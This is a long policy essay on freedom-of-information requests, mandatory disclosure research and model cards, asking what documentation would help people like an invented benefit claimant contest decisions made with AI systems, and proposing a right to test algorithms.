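Congress passed the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) in the 1960s so that the public, and especially the press, could find out what the federal government was doing. But *FOIA, Inc.* (2016), by the American law professor Margaret Kwoka, describes how businesses use it, including companies that do nothing but obtain federal records and resell them.

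For *First-Person FOIA* (2018), Kwoka asked for request logs from 22 agencies that enforce the law or provide benefits. Only six sent logs detailed enough to use, so she added three that were already public. In these logs, agencies usually black out the subject of a request if it is a private individual. Almost nobody except that individual or her representative could obtain the records, so Kwoka could use the blacked-out entries to count people's requests for their own records.

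| Agency | Requests logged, 2015 | Share Kwoka counts as first-person | What most people wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizenship and Immigration Services | 165,233 | 99% | Immigration files |
| Immigration and Customs Enforcement | 100,762 | 98% | Immigration files |
| Customs and Border Protection | 53,917 | 97% | Immigration files |
| Veterans Health Administration | 26,395 | At least 77% | Medical records |
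| Equal Employment Opportunity Commission | 17,025 | About 95% | Files on discrimination complaints |

Kwoka defines first-person requests broadly. About 11,000 of the requests to the veterans' agency, for example, were for the medical records of people who had died. She also discusses the Social Security Administration, where most requests seem to come from people researching their family history. Kwoka chose agencies that were likely to receive many personal requests.

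A broader count gave a similar result, though. Kwoka (2022) covered 60 agencies that together received 73 per cent of all federal requests in 2016. First-person requests made up 67 per cent of their total, commercial requests 8 per cent and requests from the news media 2 per cent. She couldn't classify the other 23 per cent, so journalists' share may be somewhat higher.

By the 2025 fiscal year, federal agencies were receiving 1,707,197 requests a year, more than twice as many as ten years earlier, according to the Department of Justice's *2025 Annual FOIA Report Summary* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security, which includes the three immigration agencies in the table, received 60 per cent of them. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Returning FOIA to the Press* reports that over 95 per cent of that department's requests come from noncitizens seeking their own immigration records.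 If that is still true, these people make more than half of all federal requests.

### What they need from the file

Few of these people are contesting software, but they are in much the same position as Linda Marsh. An official has made a decision about them, or soon will, using records they haven't seen.

Kwoka interviewed seven immigration lawyers, some of whom request the file of every client facing deportation. One gave the example of clients whom officers once caught near the border and sent back. If the officers let such a client return voluntarily, he can leave the United States and apply for a green card from abroad. If they used a procedure called expedited removal, he isn't eligible, and if he leaves to apply he may have no way back. Many clients don't know which procedure the officers used, so the lawyer needs the one entry in the file that records it. A description of how the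 agency works could not replace that entry.

The file can also reveal an official's mistake. Another lawyer said the papers accusing his clients were sometimes wrong, partly because immigration officers didn't understand the state laws under which the clients had been convicted.

Workplace discrimination complaints show even more clearly what an explanation leaves out. When the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission finishes investigating a complaint, it sends the worker its conclusion and a summary of the investigation. The full file also includes the employer's reply and its attachments, such as workplace policies or the worker's performance records. One lawyer called these attachments "all the evidence". The employment lawyers Kwoka interviewed request the file whenever a client who has been through this process decides to sue. These clients already have an explanation but still need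 the evidence, which is the distinction Stewart draws in his survey of court cases.

People who want to challenge an institution's general conduct ask for records of many cases. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, requested the letters in which the federal health department closed its investigations into breaches of patients' privacy. Its reporters found that the department rarely fined anyone and usually just reminded hospitals and doctors of the law, even those that had broken it before. No patient could have learned this from her own file, because the pattern was visible only across a large number of letters. The reporters didn't need technical training to read them, because they were in ordinary English.

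Individuals mostly rely on lawyers to make requests and use the results. Only 28 per cent of the requests to Immigration and Customs Enforcement came from people who listed no organisation. Sixty-seven organisations, all apparently law firms, made more than 100 requests each. The busiest, a firm with two partners, made 871. Idaho's disability claimants also depended on helpers. The logs can't show how many people needed their file but had nobody to tell them to ask for it.

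### Files that arrive too late

A man from El Salvador known as WM was facing deportation from the United States. His lawyer requested his file on 22 April 2014 to prove that he had registered for Temporary Protected Status, which would have allowed him to live and work there. The file arrived two months later and showed that the government had ended his status by mistake. By then the government had deported him, and a court had agreed to halt the deportation only about a week after it happened.

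Kwoka takes this account from a brief by an association of immigration lawyers, and WM's own lawyer made the claim that the file would have saved him. But every immigration lawyer she interviewed had received a file too late to help a client. Clients in detention almost never get their files in time, because the courts handle their cases faster than the agencies handle requests. Some give up and accept deportation without learning whether the file would have given them a reason to stay.

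Other people can choose to wait for their file or risk applying without it. One woman applied for a visa for victims of crime before her file came. It turned out that the government had deported her once before. If her lawyer had known, she would have asked the government in the same application to waive the consequences of that deportation.

Delays have generally got worse. A simple request took an average of 49 days in 2025, compared with 23 days in 2015, according to the Department of Justice. Agencies ended the year with 339,671 overdue requests, 27 per cent more than the year before, and had about 800 fewer full-time staff to handle them. A worker usually has 90 days to sue after the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission closes her case, so waiting 49 days for the file would use up more than half that time.

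If an agency withholds part of the file, the person has to appeal that decision separately and perhaps sue. She then has two disputes with the same government, one of them only to get evidence for the other. Kwoka argues that people wouldn't need FOIA if agencies provided files as part of the original proceedings or let people download their own records.

This would be harder for some records. OGIS, the federal ombudsman for FOIA, points out that immigration files often contain information about other people, such as a relative who applied on the immigrant's behalf. Somebody has to protect those people's privacy however the agency releases the file. Linda Marsh's housing-benefit file might raise the same problem if she shared her home with another adult, but the council could still print her own October wages in its letter.

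### Requests in Britain

People in Britain request their own files under data-protection law, so British freedom-of-information statistics mostly count requests for other kinds of records.

Rosenbaum (2026) reports in *Asking for more* that government departments received 46,545 freedom-of-information requests in 2025, 21 per cent more than in 2024. The Department for Work and Pensions, which ranks housing-benefit claims by risk, was among those with especially large increases. Rosenbaum, who trains people to use and answer such requests, thinks AI is probably one cause. People who ask a chatbot about a problem with the state may learn that they have a right to information, and the chatbot may offer to write the request.

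That could help people like Linda Marsh, who would otherwise never think of asking. But chatbots' requests tend to be long and repetitive. Officials can already refuse a request that would cost too much to answer, and the Financial Times has reported that the government is discussing lowering the cost limit. A short question about one number would be less likely to be refused than three pages of overlapping questions.

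British officials also refuse requests more often than American officials do. From January to March 2026, central government bodies in Britain refused 32 per cent of resolvable requests entirely and granted 37 per cent in full, according to the government's *Freedom of Information statistics* (2026). American agencies entirely refused only 6 per cent of the requests they decided on the merits.

British officials aren't necessarily more secretive, because most American requesters ask for their own files, and an agency can't withhold a person's file from her to protect her own privacy. It can black out other people's names or investigators' methods, which helps explain why three-quarters of the American decisions released part of the records. Someone who asks about a fraud system can't count on the American success rate.

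Disputing a refusal is often worthwhile. When people asked British government bodies to review a decision to withhold information, the reviewers reversed it at least partly in 28 per cent of cases. Rosenbaum thinks this happens because officials fear getting into trouble for wrongly releasing information but get little blame for wrongly withholding it. The 28 per cent covers only refusals that people disputed, so the share of all refusals that are wrong could be quite different, as with benefit appeals. Nobody collects the equivalent figures for English councils, so Linda Marsh can't look up how often hers reverses a refusal.

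### Asking about a fraud score

Suppose Linda Marsh's adviser sends the council this invented request:

> Please tell me how many housing-benefit claims your fraud-scoring system flagged last year, how many of those claims you ended, and how many you later restored. Please also tell me how often the system flagged people who are paid every four weeks. I would like copies of the supplier's test results and of your contract with the supplier.

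The opening questions are the easiest to use. If the council flagged 5,000 claims, ended 1,500 and later restored 600, anyone can see that it should explain what went wrong. Big Brother Watch's report on the national model depended on figures like these. A campaigner can show them to a minister or a newspaper without knowing how the model works.

The 600 restored claims would support a demand for an investigation, although, like any appeal statistics, they wouldn't be an exact count of the system's mistakes.

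The question about four-weekly pay would matter most to Linda Marsh, but it may have no answer because the council may never have collected the figures. Freedom-of-information laws give people access to existing records. According to *Data Deserts* (LoMonte, 2026), American legislatures and courts have generally avoided making agencies create new records to answer a question. LoMonte calls these gaps in records "data deserts" and considers giving agencies a duty to document, noting that governments already require private companies to record workplace injuries and the pollution they release.

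American agencies told about 486,000 requesters in 2025 that they had no records, which was the outcome of nearly 30 per cent of the requests they closed. Some people presumably asked the wrong agency, or asked for a file that nobody had ever opened on them. An agency that has never counted its mistakes gives the same reply when someone asks for the count, so we can't tell from the total how often agencies had failed to write down something important.

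The adviser could still use a reply that the council holds no such figures. A similar gap weakened Idaho's case in court. A councillor could reasonably ask why the council uses a score to help decide whose benefits to stop when it doesn't count the score's mistakes.

### Suppliers and exemptions

The supplier of an AI system probably has its test results. Records laws apply to public bodies but not directly to the private companies that sell them AI systems, a problem that *Transparency's AI Problem* discusses. Houston's school district, for example, couldn't have fully explained its teachers' scores even if it had granted their requests.

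*Transparency's AI Problem* recommends using the government's power as a customer. Public bodies could consider a company's openness as well as its price, and make sharing data a condition of the contract. The proposal has drawbacks, as its author accepts. For example, a small council may have little bargaining power, and a condition in next year's contract won't help with a system the council has already bought. But it is one of the few remedies here that a councillor could pursue before anyone has lost a benefit. She would need to ask whether the council is entitled to see the test results and whether it may pass them on.

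The contract should be easier to get, since the council must have a copy. It might show what the supplier promised about accuracy and who is responsible for mistakes. But officials sometimes withhold contracts too. Journalists investigating surveillance technology in New Orleans found that the city often kept purchase contracts from the public. The Lens, a local news outlet, received incomplete and inaccurate replies to some of its requests.

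New Orleans was not unusual. *Is It Just Dumb Luck?* (2024) examines American law on public access to records about licence-plate readers, gunshot detectors and other technology that cities buy. Even in states that define public records broadly, officials regularly rely on exemptions, often citing law enforcement. A council could similarly cite fraud prevention to keep its score's threshold secret, but that wouldn't justify hiding how many people's benefits it had wrongly stopped.

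Federal figures are only weak evidence that trade secrets are a smaller obstacle than the court cases imply. In 2025, the exemption for trade secrets and confidential business information made up less than 1 per cent of all the exemptions that American agencies cited, compared with 23 per cent for the exemption covering investigators' techniques and procedures. But so many requests are for immigration files, which hardly ever contain companies' secrets, that these figures show little about what happens when someone asks for an algorithm.

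It is also unclear how far these laws give people a right to the algorithm itself, though for many challengers this matters less than it seems. The code wasn't enough for the Houston teachers' expert, and Linda Marsh's adviser would have even less use for it. A spreadsheet of past claims, with names removed, would be more helpful. If it listed how often each person was paid and whether the system flagged the claim, a volunteer who could sort a table might find the payday problem in an afternoon. If the council objected that tenants could be recognised from their details, it could supply totals for each pay pattern instead.

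### Publishing documents before anyone asks

Public bodies could avoid many requests by publishing what people repeatedly ask for. Kwoka recommends this for the records that businesses buy and sell, because everyone would get them on equal terms and officials would have more time for other requests. American law requires agencies to publish records requested three or more times, unless an exemption applies. An English council could adopt the same rule voluntarily. If three tenants' advisers asked how many flagged claims it had later restored, it could publish the figure on its website every year.

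Public registers of algorithms, such as Britain's and the EU database, publish information before anyone requests it. They are most useful to someone who doesn't yet know what to ask for. If Linda Marsh's council had an entry in the British register, her adviser could find out that the fraud score existed and what it was for, then write a much more precise request. Without it, she might ask about "artificial intelligence" and be told the council has none, because the department that bought the system considers it ordinary fraud-prevention software.

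But officials decide in advance what a register should contain. Kwoka points out that no one writing such a rule can predict exactly which records will matter, whereas requests let outsiders choose the subject. Someone designing a register's form would probably include boxes for the system's purpose and its data, but not for paydays.

Registers and requests therefore work best together. A council could add the questions it receives, and its answers, to the system's entry in the register. The next adviser would see that someone had asked about four-weekly pay, and might learn that the council had refused to answer or had no figures. Over time, the entry would depend less on what the council had expected people to ask.

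## When does disclosure reassure people instead of helping them object?

Linda Marsh's council could publish its error rates, answer every request and keep its register entry up to date, and still hear nothing from most of the tenants it had treated wrongly. For decades, governments have made organisations publish information about food, loans, medicine and pollution. Researchers have found that people ignore much of it, and in some experiments an honest disclosure left them worse off. Nearly all this research is about people choosing a product or taking advice, so it is only indirect evidence about people who want to contest a decision.

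### Facts that people can act on

In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) examined 15 American and three international disclosure policies. In the policies that worked, the information became part of the existing routines of both its readers and the organisations that published it. Customers saw a fact, understood it and bought something different, and the company noticed and improved its product. A policy can also change what people do without achieving its purpose. For example, a nutrition label doesn't reduce heart disease if shoppers respond by choosing biscuits with less sugar but more saturated fat.

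Readers use a fact if they understand it, receive it when they are deciding, and think it will help them get something they want. The safety data sheets that American employers must post about hazardous chemicals often don't meet these conditions. One study found that workers understood only about 60 per cent of the information. Even a worker who understood all of it might have little use for it, because it is hard to change jobs or persuade a manager to use a different chemical.

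Linda Marsh is in much the same position as that worker, since she can't take her claim to another council. A fact about the fraud score is worth her time only if it helps her get the decision changed.

A warning can also leave people unsure what to do. In 2002 the American government introduced a colour-coded scale for terrorist threats. Fung and colleagues report that it confused people and many individuals and organisations eventually ignored it. The notice that the EU's AI Act will require could have the same fault. If a council writes only that it used a high-risk AI system, a claimant learns there may be something to worry about but not what to check.

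Disclosure can work even if nobody reads it. According to *Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013), some chemical companies that had to disclose their toxic pollution began reducing it before the public and press had responded. Similarly, a supplier might fix the payday fault if it had to print its error rate for people paid every four weeks.

An organisation might also improve only the number it publishes. When hospitals have to report only some aspects of patient safety, they may neglect the others or discourage high-risk patients. A supplier of fraud scores could easily do the same if councils judged it on accuracy. In the earlier example, it could have raised its accuracy by flagging nobody.

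Weil and colleagues advise governments to consider tools other than disclosure when nobody agrees on how to measure a risk, when experts can't explain it clearly, or when the responsible agency can't supervise the system. For example, they would ban mercury in food rather than leave shoppers to judge the danger. The risk estimates in system cards have at least the first problem, because even close readers dispute which result should count as crossing a threshold.

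### Restaurant hygiene grades

Los Angeles County's restaurant grades are the most famous success story for disclosure. In November 1997 a local television station aired hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to make restaurants display the result of their latest hygiene inspection in the window, and in January 1998 inspectors began issuing cards with a letter grade. Diners could understand the grade at a glance and go somewhere else if they didn't like it.

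Jin and Leslie reported in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003) that the cards raised inspection scores by about 5 per cent. They also found that restaurants with an A took in about 5 per cent more money than those with a B, whereas hygiene scores had made no difference to revenue before the cards, and that the number of people in hospital with food-related illnesses fell by 20 per cent.

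Scores could have risen because inspectors became more lenient once a bad grade could drive away a restaurant's customers. Jin and Leslie used the third result, the hospital figures, to show that kitchens had really become cleaner.

The researchers compared Los Angeles with the rest of California from 1995 to 1999. As a simplified example, suppose that admissions for food poisoning fell from 100 to 70 in Los Angeles and from 100 to 90 elsewhere. They would attribute the extra fall of 20 to the grades. This is reasonable only if admissions would have changed in the same way in both places without the grades.

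Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, used hospital records from 1983 to 2009 to show that a large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the grades were introduced. Admissions in Los Angeles had peaked around 1994 and were already falling when grading began. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to other Southern Californian counties, they found almost the same "effect", although none of those counties had changed its grading rules.

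Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion in a reply, but acknowledged that the fall in Los Angeles was not statistically significant when compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. That is possible, but it can't explain a decline that began several years before the first card went up.

Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the other two results. If those are correct, diners paid attention to the grades and restaurants had a reason to want an A. But without the hospital figures, it is much harder to tell whether kitchens became cleaner or inspectors became more lenient. The Transparency Policy Project mentions some evidence of growing leniency, as well as grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York. An A on a dirty restaurant is worse than no grade, because a diner who might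 have hesitated goes in.

The claim about illness was influential. Nearly 30 places worldwide adopted restaurant grades after the 2003 paper, and someone cited the claim in 61 per cent of the policy debates that Ho and colleagues identified. Anyone who wants to grade AI systems this way should ask whether grades would improve the systems, since a popular grade can still be misleading.

A different design may be more useful to people who want to object. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes an experiment with San Francisco and Yelp, a business review website. It reports that posting hygiene scores on Yelp reduced people's intention to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12 per cent compared with higher-scoring ones. An alert shown only for restaurants with poor conditions reduced it by another 9 per cent. Restaurants that had received an alert were less likely to get a second one.

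An alert of this kind discourages people from using bad restaurants without making them suspicious of good ones. A similar warning about AI systems would need somebody who could reliably identify the bad ones, as an inspector who has been in the kitchen does for restaurants. In a model card, the supplier evaluates its own system.

### The argument for giving up on disclosure

Some critics doubt that better design can save mandatory disclosure. Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue in *The Failure of Mandated Discourse* (2011) that it often harms the people it should serve. Lawmakers require disclosure because ordinary people know less than the specialists they deal with, but many of these people can't use what the specialists tell them for the same reason. Ben-Shahar and Schneider later wrote a book on the subject, *More Than You Wanted to Know*, and summarised it in *The Failed Reign of Mandated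 Disclosure* (The Regulatory Review, 2015).

Simplifying a document doesn't necessarily help. America's Consumer Financial Protection Bureau designed a mortgage form that did well in laboratory tests, but at a real closing the borrower receives at least 50 forms, which can easily total more than a hundred pages. Ben-Shahar and Schneider call this the accumulation problem. Each form that lawmakers require takes up some of the reader's attention, and nobody is responsible for the total. *TMI?* (Bubb, 2015) repeats their book's example of Richard Posner, a famous American judge, who said "I didn't read, I just signed" about his own home-loan papers.

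From December 2027, a benefit claimant in the EU might get a similar but smaller pile of documents, containing a notice about AI, a privacy notice, the decision itself and instructions for appealing. If the AI notice comes first, she may have less patience left for the paragraph that states her income.

Two parts of the argument are less convincing for AI. Ben-Shahar and Schneider write mostly about people who are about to sign something and want to get on with it. Linda Marsh has already lost her benefit, so she has a much stronger reason to read. They also claim that experts who digest complicated information for the public don't need disclosure laws. But OpenAI published a framework to comply with California's law, which let the Midas Project accuse it of leaving risk tiers out of its system cards, and the lawyers in Idaho needed a court to get the budget formula. These documents mattered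 even though almost nobody else read them.

In *Defending Disclosure*, published in The Regulatory Review, the business professor Eric Orts objects that the book leaves out successes such as the Energy Star label for efficient appliances. He also accuses it of confusing information that governments require with terms that companies write to protect themselves, such as the long conditions for using iTunes. Readers can easily make the same mistake with model cards. Most limitations sections in popular cards contain disclaimers, and someone who has read a few of these may reasonably conclude that the whole card is there to protect the developer.

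Bubb agrees that disclosure often fails to teach people anything, but says it can still change what they do. After Starbucks began posting calorie counts, the average purchase contained 6 per cent fewer calories. Customers' knowledge of the calories in their food did not improve significantly, but more of them mentioned calories, health or nutrition as a reason for their choice. The counts apparently worked by drawing attention to calories and nutrition.

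This way of influencing people can mislead some of them, as Bubb illustrates with the graphic pictures that American regulators wanted to put on cigarette packets. About half of smokers die from an illness caused by smoking. In the survey data he used, 41.5 per cent of smokers underestimated that risk, so a frightening picture would bring their beliefs closer to the truth. The other 58.5 per cent had it about right or overestimated it, so the picture would make their beliefs less accurate.

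A red warning on every benefits letter that "AI can make mistakes" would have the same flaw. It might prompt Linda Marsh to object, but it would also prompt people whose claims the council had handled correctly. A specific figure, by contrast, can worry one reader and satisfy another. Bubb makes the same point about smoking, where the correct statistic would in principle help both people who guess too low and people who guess too high.

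He concludes that researchers should test which disclosures work, without assuming in advance that they are useful or useless.

### Advisers who admit a conflict of interest

A company that writes a system card has a conflict of interest, since it makes more money if readers conclude that its model is safe. Admitting this may not help readers judge its claims. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice worse, and that people don't allow for the bias as much as they should.

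They ran an experiment with jars of coins, which Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes in detail. Each of the 147 student participants was either an adviser or an estimator. Advisers examined six jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. Estimators saw a jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, read an adviser's suggestion and guessed the jar's value. They earned more for accurate guesses.

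Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate. The rest earned more when the estimator guessed too high, and estimators in half of the conflict conditions saw this disclosed in large bold type under the suggestion. The jars held $18.16 on average.

| What the adviser earned more for | Did the estimator know? | Average suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate guess | Yes | $16.48 |
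| A high guess | No | $20.16 |
| A high guess | Yes | $24.16 |

*The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) reports that when advisers' conflicts of interest were disclosed, the people estimating a jar's value earned less and the advisers earned more. Advisers suggested values $3.32 above what they privately believed when the conflict was secret, and more than $7 above when it was disclosed. To make up for the difference, estimators needed to discount the advice by about $4 more than they did without disclosure, but they did not discount it enough. A later experiment with house prices produced similar results.

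Cain and his co-authors suggest two reasons for the advisers' behaviour. Some may have exaggerated because they expected the estimator to discount their suggestions. Others may have felt less guilty because the estimator had fair warning. In a follow-up study, people did judge misleading advice less unethical when the adviser had disclosed a conflict of interest.

The second reason applies more obviously to AI companies. Civil-society researchers complained to Kawakami and colleagues that a Microsoft document seemed to pass responsibility to the customer. A supplier that has printed "always check the claimant's income" may feel less need to fix the payday fault. The parallel is plausible, but the students in the coin experiment weren't writing technical documentation, and a company's lawyers may restrain it in ways that didn't apply to them.

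Readers have trouble ignoring a number even when they know someone chose it to mislead them. In another experiment from the dissertation, 112 students answered questions about facts such as the population of the United States. Each question came with a suggested answer that was 50 per cent too high or too low. Some students read that the suggestion came from someone trying to push their answer up or down. Their answers moved strongly towards the suggestions, and the warnings made no significant difference. A councillor who knows that the supplier wants to keep its contract may therefore still start from the supplier's figure of 95 per cent.

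### Less trust, but fewer refusals

Disclosure can also put pressure on the person who receives it. Loewenstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which people chose between two dice, each with its own prizes. Die A's prizes were worth more than twice as much on average as die B's, and about 92 per cent of people in pilot tests preferred die A. Some advisers would get a roll of their own only if the person they advised chose die B.

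Among people whose adviser recommended die B, 52 per cent took it when the adviser didn't mention a conflict of interest, and 81 per cent took it when the adviser disclosed one. Those told of the conflict trusted the advice less, but they felt awkward about refusing because refusing would have looked like an accusation or a reluctance to help. In a separate role-playing study, people who heard a doctor admit to a financial interest also trusted him less and felt less comfortable turning down his recommendation.

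The dice experiment suggests that a document could reduce both readers' trust in an AI system and their objections to it. Anyone who evaluated the document by asking readers how much they trust the system would find them more sceptical, even though fewer of them refused.

The pressure could easily arise in a face-to-face meeting, but it probably wouldn't come from a PDF on a company's website, because the reader isn't facing anyone they might offend. If the caseworker who ended Linda Marsh's benefit told her in person that he had relied on the fraud score, and then asked whether she was happy with that, she might find it hard to say no. In the experiments, people were less likely to follow bad advice when they could decide in private, when they had time to cool off, or when an outside source told them about the conflict without the adviser knowing.

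A second, unbiased opinion led people to give less weight to biased advice only when they received both at the same time, knew which was which, and could see that the biased advice was clearly off. By that standard, a supplier's accuracy figure should appear beside an independent one for the same system. An outside tester's report would be less useful if it came months later or addressed a different question.

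### When disclosure does improve advice

Other researchers have found that disclosure can reduce bias. It did so in one experiment where advisers could gain or lose a reputation over several rounds, and in another where listeners could punish them. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, doubt that these results apply to ordinary life. In those experiments, advisers knew a narrow range that contained the right answer. Listeners could often find out afterwards that the advice had fallen outside that range, and so know that the adviser had lied.

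A doctor who prescribes a drug made by a company that pays her is rarely in that position. She may honestly believe it is the best drug, and nobody can easily prove otherwise. Cain and Banker argue that most harmful bias is like this, and that disclosure does little about it. Reputation doesn't reliably fix the problem either. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, another coin-jar experiment, Deck and Tracy gave advisers reputations to protect and concluded that mandatory disclosure could still make the problem worse.

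Cain and Banker's distinction fits AI documents well. The dispute over OpenAI's missing risk tiers is close to the experiments in which disclosure worked, because anyone could compare the promise with the cards and the state can seek a penalty. A company's judgment that the risk of catastrophic harm is "low" is more like the doctor's prescription. It may be sincere and still too favourable, and no one can check it afterwards as they could check an estimate of the coins in a jar.

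### People choosing among AI systems

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, tested disclosure with simulated AI systems. Their 330 participants each made 30 decisions about whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan, and whether a hotel review was fake. For each decision, participants could answer on their own or pick one of ten AI systems to answer for them. They learned immediately whether the answer was right, and earned money if it was.

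Good systems were right 90 per cent of the time, and bad ones 15 per cent. Some participants saw no information about the systems. Others saw an accuracy score from earlier tests, but a third of the bad systems had scored as well as the good ones because they had learned from poor data. The last group also saw the quality of the data, which exposed every bad system.

The accuracy score was therefore true but incomplete, like many figures in a model card. How much it could help depended on how many bad systems there were. The table gives the chance of a right answer when somebody picks at random from all the systems and from only those with a high score. The researchers expected people working alone to be right about 55 per cent of the time.

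| Bad systems out of ten | Any system | Any system with a high score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% |
| 6 | 45% | 65% |
| 9 | 23% | 34% |

When six systems are bad, a sensible person should answer alone if she has no information, but use a high-scoring system if she can see the scores. When nine are bad, even a high score isn't a good enough reason to use a system.

Participants were quite good at using the scores to avoid bad systems, which gave them the equivalent of about 1.2 extra right answers per ten decisions when three systems were bad, and 0.8 when six were. With nine bad systems, the gain was too small to be statistically significant. The scores did not significantly change how often people used AI in any of the three cases, so there was no clear sign that an incomplete label had reassured them in general. But each group had only 50 people, which is too few to rule out a modest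 effect.

People relied on AI too much even when most of the systems were bad. When nine out of ten systems were bad, participants who had no information or only the accuracy score still handed about a third of their decisions to the AI. They got immediate feedback every time, but learned little from it and underestimated the number of bad systems.

Complete information had a large effect. The 30 people who received it also faced nine bad systems, but they could identify the good one with certainty and almost never chose another. Even so, they used it for only 57.7 per cent of decisions, so they got about five fewer answers right out of 30 than if they had used it every time. Erlei and colleagues suggest that they may have been overconfident, wanted to stay in control, or had lingering doubts about AI.

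This is more encouraging than the experiments on overreliance, in which explanations often made people accept wrong advice. The difference may be that a quality label helps people compare systems, while an explanation supports one answer. But the researchers wrote the labels and made sure they were accurate. A real supplier can choose its test and may leave out the score that would put buyers off.

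### From choosing to objecting

Like Erlei's participants, a councillor deciding which fraud system to buy has a choice. She can reject one supplier for another, or keep the council's existing checks. Linda Marsh can't choose, so the same label would be useful to her only as evidence in a dispute.

| Feature | Where the evidence comes from | How far it carries over to contesting AI |
|---|---|---|
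| The reader can quickly check the claim | Experiments with AI advice, such as the maze study | Fairly well, though they measured wrong answers |
| It helps the reader tell good systems from bad | Erlei's experiment | Partly, since people chose systems but did not contest them |
| A warning appears only on bad systems | The Yelp experiment with restaurants | By analogy |
| The reader has time and privacy to decide | The dice experiments | By analogy, mainly to meetings with officials |
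| An independent figure appears beside the company's own | Experiments on conflicting advice | By analogy |
| The reader can do something with the fact | Case studies of disclosure policies | By analogy, but the court cases point the same way |
| It doesn't compete with many other documents | Studies of mortgages and similar paperwork | By analogy |

The first two rows have the strongest evidence because their experiments used AI advice or simulated AI systems. Suppliers can also imitate these features most easily. For example, a model card can contain an accuracy score that looks like Erlei's label but comes from a test the supplier picked because the system did well on it.

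In all these studies, refusing was also easy. A diner could walk to another restaurant, and a participant could click a different button. To object, Linda Marsh would have to find her payslips, ring a stranger and perhaps wait weeks for an answer while her rent fell due. A document that changes what people choose may therefore have a much smaller effect on how many object.

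## What would a document built for challenge contain, and how could it be tested?

Researchers have rarely given people a document about an AI system and then recorded whether they objected to the system. One experiment with a one-page card comes close. It shows that lay people argue better when they have a clear summary, but it does not show whether they can tell a faulty system from a sound one. A document built for challenge would also need the kinds of evidence that have won disputes elsewhere. An experiment of moderate size could show whether the document worked.

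### The impact card experiment

In *Impact Assessment Card* (2025), Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues asked 235 people to write emails for or against an AI system. Of these, 65 were AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 ordinary people chosen to reflect the American population. The researchers invented two supermarket systems, a checkout that recognises customers' faces and a camera that reads number plates in the car park. Each participant read about one system on a card and the other in a full impact assessment report.

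The card and the report covered the same topics, including the system's data, accuracy, benefits and risks, and where to report a problem. The ordinary participants then emailed the organisation using the system to ask it to remove the system or to thank it, and gave their reasons. Two of the researchers scored each email from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had used.

| Ordinary participants (average) | With the report | With the card |
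|---|---|---|
| Quality of the email, out of 5 | 1.91 | 2.92 |
| Arguments in the email | 1.57 | 2.34 |
| Usability of the document, out of 100 | 49 | 63 |
| Time taken | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s |

This is a large improvement. Ordinary people with the card even got better marks than compliance experts with the report, who averaged 2.31.

But the marks measured how well people used the information they had, and nobody planted a fault for them to find. A persuasive email based on a misleading card could have got full marks. The marking scheme also rewarded breadth, since an email had to mention at least two risks and two ways of reducing them to score 3. One sentence about her paydays might win back Linda Marsh's benefit, but it would probably have scored 2 at best.

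We also can't tell whether the card changed how many people objected, because Bogucka and colleagues don't report the number of objections for each document. They do report that people who argued against a system had about 40 per cent lower odds of preferring the card than people who argued for one. Objectors may have wanted more detail to support their case, or supporters may have liked that the card lists the benefits before the risks. The researchers made the benefits prominent because they thought public debate focused too much on the risks.

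After the experiment, the researchers drew up a card for an imaginary system that helps officials allocate housing benefit. According to the card, the system correctly approves 85 per cent of the applicants who qualify. This figure is useful and plainly worded, but the reader still has to work out that the system fails to approve 15 of every 100 applicants who qualify. The card also recommends that refusal letters list the criteria an applicant didn't meet and explain how to appeal. Linda Marsh needs such a letter more than the card. They did not test this card on anyone.

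### A right to test the system

Nobody can predict every question a claimant will have, so even a good page will leave some out. Stewart found that successful challengers relied on verification, comparison and testing, and proposes a legal right to testing. People could use this right without suing anyone.

The right would apply whenever an algorithm played a material part in a decision against someone. That person would have 30 days to request access, and could then submit up to 50 altered versions of her own details. For each version she would see the new score, its margin of uncertainty and how it ranked against other people's, but not the system's code or training data. The organisation would have to run these tests on the version of the model that made the decision. If it hadn't kept that version, whoever heard her appeal would presume in her favour.

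Regulators would list the kinds of change that shouldn't affect a result, such as writing a date in a different format. If such a change did affect the result, that would be grounds for appeal in any of four situations. Stewart gives an example of each, with higher percentiles meaning better rankings.

| What the altered version does | Example |
|---|---|
| Reverses the decision | The score rises from 0.42 to 0.71, past a threshold of 0.60 |
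| Moves the ranking by more than 15 percentile points | A different name moves an applicant from the 23rd to the 41st percentile |
| Moves the ranking by more than 5 points when the applicant is within 10 points of the threshold | An applicant drops from the 56th to the 48th percentile, with the threshold at the 60th |
| Fits a known pattern of discrimination in at least three tests | Terms that suggest an older applicant keep lowering the score |

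None of these results would reverse the decision automatically. They would oblige the organisation to explain why the change mattered.

The limits are rough. Based on informal testing, Stewart believes that meaningless changes usually move a ranking by 2 to 5 points. He estimates that a limit of 10 points would send about 40 per cent of altered versions for review, and a limit of 20 points only 8 per cent. The 5-point limit for people near the threshold is barely above his estimate of random variation, so some of them could gain grounds for appeal by chance.

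His main example is Maria, an invented 58-year-old who applies for a senior engineering job. The employer's system scores her 0.42, below the 0.60 she needs. Her score rises to 0.71 when she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, and to 0.58 when she changes her name from Maria Gonzalez to Michael Gordon. It rises to 0.64 when she rewords "25 years enterprise" as "extensive full-stack", and to 0.69 when she replaces some older technologies on her CV with newer ones. If the employer can only answer that it trained the system on past data and doesn't know why these changes matter, Maria wins.

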